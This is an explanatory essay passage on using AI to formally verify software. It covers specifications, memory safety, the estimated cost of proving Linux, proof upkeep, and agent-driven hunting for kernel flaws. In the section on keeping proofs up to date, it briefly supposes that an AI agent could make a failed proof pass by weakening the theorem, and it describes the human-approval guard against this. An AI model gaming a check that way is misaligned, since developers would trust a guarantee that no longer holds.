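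Programmers can also make proofs easier by restricting what they write. Dafny normally requires every loop to have a quantity that shrinks on each pass. Rust's compiler enforces rules about which parts of a program may change a piece of memory, and it rejects some harmless programs that break them. Programmers accept this because the compiler can check the rules automatically, whereas no algorithm can decide for every unrestricted program whether it is safe.

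### Which software has a definition of correct behaviour

In practice, the larger obstacle is that somebody has to state what a program should do. This is much easier for some kinds of software than others, and the table lists them roughly from easiest to hardest.

| Software | Someone could prove that | Hard to state precisely |
|---|---|---|
| Cryptography | the code computes what the standard prescribes | nobody will ever find a way to learn the key |
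| Parsers, which read messages and files | reading back a written message gives the original | a damaged file opens the way its owner hopes |
| Compilers | the machine code behaves like the source code | error messages help the programmer |
| Kernels | one program cannot read another's memory without permission | the computer feels responsive |
| Access control | the software applies every rule exactly as written | the rules give the right people access |
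| Databases | a power cut never leaves a transfer half finished | the stored records are true |
| Distributed systems | no two servers settle on different values | the service stays usable on a bad network |
| User interfaces | the program never deletes a file without asking | people find the program easy to use |
| Business rules | the program calculates a benefit by the written formula | the formula treats an unforeseen case fairly |
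| Programs with learned components | the car never receives a command above the speed limit | the network recognizes every pedestrian |

Databases have requirements that are easy to state and very hard to test. Suppose a customer moves £100 between two accounts, and the power fails after the database has subtracted the money from one account but before it has added it to the other. Let S be the stored data before the transfer, S′ the data after it, and D(k) what the disk holds if the power fails at moment k. The requirement is

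for every k: recover(D(k)) = S or recover(D(k)) = S′.

Testers can try many values of k, while a proof covers all of them. In *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?*, de Moura proposes such a proof as a goal for SQLite, a database found in every smartphone. He also wants a proof that somebody reading the data during a transfer never sees the transfer half done. Both proofs would have to assume that the disk has stored whatever it reports as stored.

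De Moura describes Veil, a distributed-systems verifier that Ilya Sergey's group built on Lean. The group used it on Rabia, a protocol that servers use to agree on a value, such as the next entry in a shared record. They proved, for any number of servers, that no two settle on different values and that the value they settle on is one that a server proposed. In the process, they found an inconsistency that two separate tools had missed in an earlier formal verification of Rabia.

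Business rules look easier than they are, because laws and contracts already put them in writing. Suppose a household receives a weekly benefit B, less 50p for every pound it earns above £100:

benefit(e) = max(0, B − 0.5 × max(0, e − 100)).

A verifier could prove that nobody ends up poorer by earning more, because each extra pound of earnings reduces the benefit by at most 50p. But the formula doesn't settle what counts as this week's earnings for a carpenter who receives one payment for six months' work. If the law doesn't settle it either, a programmer has to decide, and the proof will hold whatever she decides.

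Proofs about such rules are still useful. Mehta mentions that French researchers have used formal verification to catch bugs in software that calculates family benefits. According to SiliconANGLE's *Pramaana Labs raises $27M to make AI prove its answers* (2026), the start-up Pramaana Labs wants to check AI systems' answers against the rules of fields such as tax, medical diagnosis and financial compliance, and to withhold any answer it can't prove. Tax is a plausible place to start, but medical diagnosis is much harder because doctors don't work from a complete set of rules.

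Social media services have even less to check their code against. Bogdan Vasilescu, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, says in The Indian Express' *AI writes buggy code. A Silicon Valley startup wants to fix it* that "you can't always specify what it means for computer code to be correct". Engineers could prove that a user never sees posts from people she has blocked, but not that her feed shows what she wants to see.

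With learned components, the difficulty is built in. Engineers use a neural network to recognize pedestrians because nobody can define a pedestrian in terms of camera pixels, and for the same reason nobody can write the specification. They can still prove things about the ordinary code around the network. If that code sets

speed = min(speed the network requests, limit),

then the command never exceeds the limit, whatever the network does. Proving how the car then behaves on the road would require a model of the physical world.

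It is hard to say how much of the world's software belongs in each row, but there is an enormous amount of business software alone. De Moura notes that Amazon Web Services used AI to modernize 40 million lines of code for Toyota, written in COBOL, an old language for business programs. That code, from a single company, is about as long as the Linux kernel.

Some industries do have detailed documents to start from. VentureBeat's *Theorem wants to stop AI written bugs before they ship* describes a company that turned a 1,500-page specification into 16,000 lines of code. But a model could miss many requirements in a document that long. In the experiment by Tagliaferro and colleagues, a model missed 28 of 71 requirements in descriptions of only three robot scenarios.

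### Properties that need no description of the task

A proof can be useful without a complete specification. *Memory safety* means that a program reads and writes only memory that belongs to it at that moment. Wherever a program uses element `i` of a list `a`, it has to satisfy

0 ≤ i < length of a,

whether the list contains customers or encryption keys. A tool can generate this obligation from the code, so nobody has to ask the user what she wants. Much the same goes for requirements such as never dividing by zero. Engineers could therefore prove that a social media service has no memory errors, even though nobody can specify its feed.

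Programmers can get this guarantee without writing proofs by using "safe" Rust, in which the compiler rules out memory errors. IBTimes UK's *The Other Half of the AI Boom* describes how the start-up Asari AI had agents translate four C libraries, one of them used in spacecraft, into safe Rust. The agents translated the tests first and then the program, and accepted the result only when the old and new versions gave identical outputs. Memory safety holds for every input, but the evidence that the translations behave like the originals comes only from the tests. The article is promotional, but the company has published the translated code, so others can check it.

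Unsafe Rust is harder to verify. According to Runtime Verification's *From Rust Source Code to Mathematical Proof*, the company's method handles safe code. For programs with a lot of unsafe code, including parts of Signal, the company proposes evaluating additional tools, such as Anneal, before promising anything.

Another requirement that needs no description of the task is that a new version of a program does the same as the old one:

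for every input x: new(x) = old(x).

*Agentic Verified Optimization of Real-World Software* (2026) has agents search for a faster version of an existing program and a proof that the two versions are equivalent. De Moura suggests using this for new software too. A user and an AI system would write a slow program that is obviously correct, and the AI system would then write a fast one and prove that it gives the same results.

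Proving that a new program is equivalent to the one it replaces could matter a great deal for old business software, because the old code may be the only complete record of what a company's systems do. The new program would also have the old one's mistakes, but the company may want this if its other systems depend on them.

Partial properties such as memory safety can be verified across the most software because experts can state them once for millions of programs, but proving them guarantees little about whether a program does its job. For example, the largest-element program would still be memory-safe if it always returned 0.

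### What would it cost to prove Linux correct?

The Linux kernel runs in Android phones, cloud data centres and supercomputers, and has more than 40 million lines of code. In *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean*, proofs cost a few dollars per line. At an assumed $3 a line, proving the whole kernel would cost

40,000,000 × $3 = $120,000,000.

The $120 million is less than the $200 million that Axiom Math, a start-up working on verification, raised in March 2026. The original seL4 proof took 20 person-years for 8,700 lines. At that rate, Linux would take about 92,000 person-years. AI would thus have brought an impractical project within the budgets of a few large companies. But the $120 million is only an illustration, and it could be wrong by a large factor.

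The measured price comes from functions with exact published standards, but Linux has no formal specification. Its documentation describes many functions in English. Its developers also try never to break programs that people already use, so some of what the kernel must do is recorded only in those programs. Somebody would have to work out these requirements before the proofs could start.

Kernel code also runs on several processors at once. If two processors each carry out ten steps, the steps can interleave in

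20! / (10! × 10!) = 184,756

different orders. With three processors there are more than five trillion, and a fault may appear in only one of them. Suppose that two processors each add 1 to a counter that stands at 7. If both read the 7 before either writes its result, both write 8, and one addition is lost. A proof has to exclude this for all shared data. The cryptographic functions behind the price estimate are mostly calculations that don't have to deal with such interference.

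The programming language also affects how hard software is to verify. Most of Linux is written in C, so proofs about it would have to include the reasoning about memory that Aeneas can leave out for Rust.

Then there is upkeep. According to Linux Magazine's *AI Helped Develop a Linux Exploit*, version 7.4 of the kernel has nearly 42 million lines and is the largest merge of new code in its history. Suppose developers changed a tenth of the kernel each year, and each changed line also broke the proof of one other line. At $3 a line, repairs would cost

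0.1 × 2 × $120,000,000 = $24,000,000 a year.

These rates are guesses, but they show that upkeep could exceed the original cost within a few years.

Prices may also fall. If the price per line halved every year, the proof would cost $15 million after three years. The cost of deciding what Linux should do would probably fall more slowly, because people have to review those decisions.

### Keeping proofs up to date

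A proof can stop working even if nobody changes the program. In *Developing Formally Proven Code with AI*, Ochem (2026) describes SPARK code he had proved seven years earlier, which copies memory safely. The code was still correct, but the latest version of the prover searched for proofs differently and could no longer complete them. He knew how to repair the proofs but expected it to take several days, so he kept putting it off.

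Ochem eventually gave the job to an AI agent, which finished in about an hour with a few hints. He then asked it to make the proofs easier for the prover, and it cut the time limit for each check from 600 seconds to 120. Ochem works for AdaCore, which sells SPARK tools, and this was one small program with unusually thorough annotations. Still, agents are well suited to repairing proofs, because the prover reports exactly what has failed and the old proof contains most of the ideas.

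An agent might repair a failed proof by weakening the theorem. *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* guards against this by not letting agents edit specifications, assumptions or the program while they work on proofs. If an agent needs such a change, a person has to approve it. Agents also get written instructions for repairing proofs after an update to Aeneas.

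Slow upkeep can discourage improvements to the software itself. Inc. Russia reports that Apple has verified a cryptographic library but is cautious about updating it because the reviews take so long. Faster repair by agents would help, as long as the specification stays the same. When the program's purpose changes, people have to review the specification again.

### Finding and patching flaws instead

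Most software companies look for flaws and fix them instead of proving anything about their software. AI has also made this approach much cheaper. In mid-October 2026, OpenAI had agents search Linux for flaws that let an ordinary user take full control of a computer. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's upcoming AI model built 948 working Linux root exploits* reports that the agents confirmed 948 separate flaws and wrote a patch for each, for $1,213,430 in model usage fees.

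The search cost about 1 per cent of the estimate for proving Linux, but the agents examined only the 7 per cent of the kernel that seemed most relevant to security. Punto Informatico's *OpenAI trova 948 vulnerabilità in Linux con un nuovo modello AI* puts that share at about 2.8 million lines. At $3 a line, proving them would cost $8.4 million, seven times as much as the search.

Even this comparison overstates what proof could achieve. All parts of the Linux kernel share the same memory, so a faulty driver for an old printer port can corrupt any other part. A proof about 7 per cent of the code would have to assume that the other 93 per cent doesn't do this. seL4 avoids most of this problem by keeping drivers outside the kernel, but Linux would have to be redesigned to do the same.

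The cost of the search also leaves out the work of the people who reviewed the results and of the volunteers and employees who maintain Linux. Infobae's *OpenAI gastó USD 1,2 millones en agentes de IA para hallar fallas* (2026) explains that the patches are proposals for the maintainers to evaluate. By the end of the project, the maintainers had fixed 61 of the flaws and were preparing patches for another 43, and people were publicly discussing 299 more.

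Maintainers already struggle with the number of reports. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026), which announced a programme to help them, acknowledges that "discovery alone does not protect users". In the programme's first week, engineers at the security company Trail of Bits found hundreds of bugs and proposed 64 changes to 19 projects. But Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) warns that maintainers have to separate real flaws from plausible false alarms.

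A search also doesn't show how many flaws remain. The October search found more than five times as many flaws of this kind as a July search with an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, even though developers had spent those three months strengthening the code. So the July search must have found fewer than 190. Some of the additional flaws may have been introduced after July, but the July search probably missed most of them. Nobody can tell how many the October search missed, and a better model may find them next year.

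Galois' *You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This* concludes that critical software needs proofs, which can exclude whole classes of attack in advance. Galois sells verification, so it has a commercial interest in this conclusion, and TechRadar's *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel* remarks that OpenAI's report reads like marketing. Patching improves the Linux that people use today without waiting for a specification, while proof makes more sense for a small, slowly changing component that many other programs rely on.

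### Will proof become ordinary practice?

In December 2025, Kleppmann predicted that AI would bring formal verification into mainstream software engineering. He argued that for most software, the expected cost of bugs has been lower than the cost of the proofs that would prevent them, so cheaper proofs should make more software worth verifying.

Suppose the shop owner's program has 100 lines and a 10 per cent chance of a bug that would cost her $2,000. Her expected loss is $200. A proof at $3 a line would cost $300, which is more than she expects to lose, but at 50 cents a line it would cost $50 and be worth buying if it ruled out the bug and she spent little time on the specification.

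The evidence since then supports Kleppmann's view on the cost of proofs, but gives less support to his view that culture will soon be the limiting factor. He expected specifications to become the main challenge, but was reassured that writing one is much quicker than writing a proof by hand. That comparison no longer helps now that agents write the proofs, and DeepMind's researchers spent most of their effort on Signal's specifications. He also called errors in translating between formal and ordinary language a manageable risk, but somebody still has to show how to manage it. The programmers tested by Kaufman and colleagues approved about half of the incorrect postconditions they saw.

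Another obstacle, which Kleppmann himself points out, is that bugs often hurt users instead of the developers. A company that loses little when its software fails has little reason to buy even a cheap proof.

De Moura's forecast, from February 2026, is confident but narrower. He expects developers to rebuild critical software with proofs, layer by layer, starting with cryptography, basic libraries, storage, parsers and compilers. People can state the correct behaviour of most of these kinds of software, and the successes with encryption and compression fit his forecast well. He adds that components proved against shared specifications are guaranteed to work together, which is true only if every component has such a proof and the specifications cover everything that passes between them. The Lean version of zlib failed in its unproved archive code and in the runtime underneath, and mixtures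 of proved and unproved code will be normal for a long time.

Swarat Chaudhuri, who worked on the Signal proof, is more cautious. According to Infobae, he told Wired that his team would like to scale this to all the world's software, but that there is a long way to go. He also doesn't want AI systems to set the goals and write the proofs without human control. This fits his own project, in which experts reviewed every specification for a small, thoroughly studied piece of software. DeepMind suggests medical devices and power grids as later targets, according to Chaudhuri and colleagues, but specifications for both would have to account for the physical world.

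The start-up &Truth, which has raised $70 million, wants to automate verification for any programming language. Its chief scientist is Ilya Sergey, and according to Inc. Russia it has hired Sun, whose CryptoProver verified curve25519-dalek. Its co-founder Clark Barrett, a Stanford professor, argues that the methods behind recent proofs in mathematics can also verify software. Metz of The New York Times objects that software is much messier than mathematics and that designers can't anticipate everything that happens once people start using it.

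A proof can't eliminate the risk that software violates a requirement nobody has stated. Axiom's supporters nevertheless claim that Axiom eliminates the risk of both wrong outputs and unforeseen attacks, and they hope to verify every line of AI-generated code (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

Harmonic's expansion into C and chip designs is a more specific test of how much software could be verified this way. According to CNA's *Robinhood CEO's AI startup Harmonic expands into software, chip design verification*, the American fusion laboratory DIII-D said that Harmonic's Aristotle needed only four hours to rewrite some of the software that controls its reactor. The laboratory supplied one research paper and a 254-word prompt. A proof could show that such software follows the paper, but experiments would still be needed to check whether the paper is right about the reactor.

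June Andronick and Gerwin Klein of Proofcraft warn that AI-written specifications can create false security. They have unusual experience, as Klein led the seL4 proof, but also a commercial interest, as their company sells expert verification. The experiments support their warning, since the programmers tested by Kaufman and colleagues were no less confident when they were wrong. But Claude wrote arguably valid specifications for nearly all of CLEVER's short exercises. The danger is therefore probably smallest for simple functions and greatest for large programs, where a missing requirement is hardest to notice and a developer is most tempted to let an AI system write the specification.
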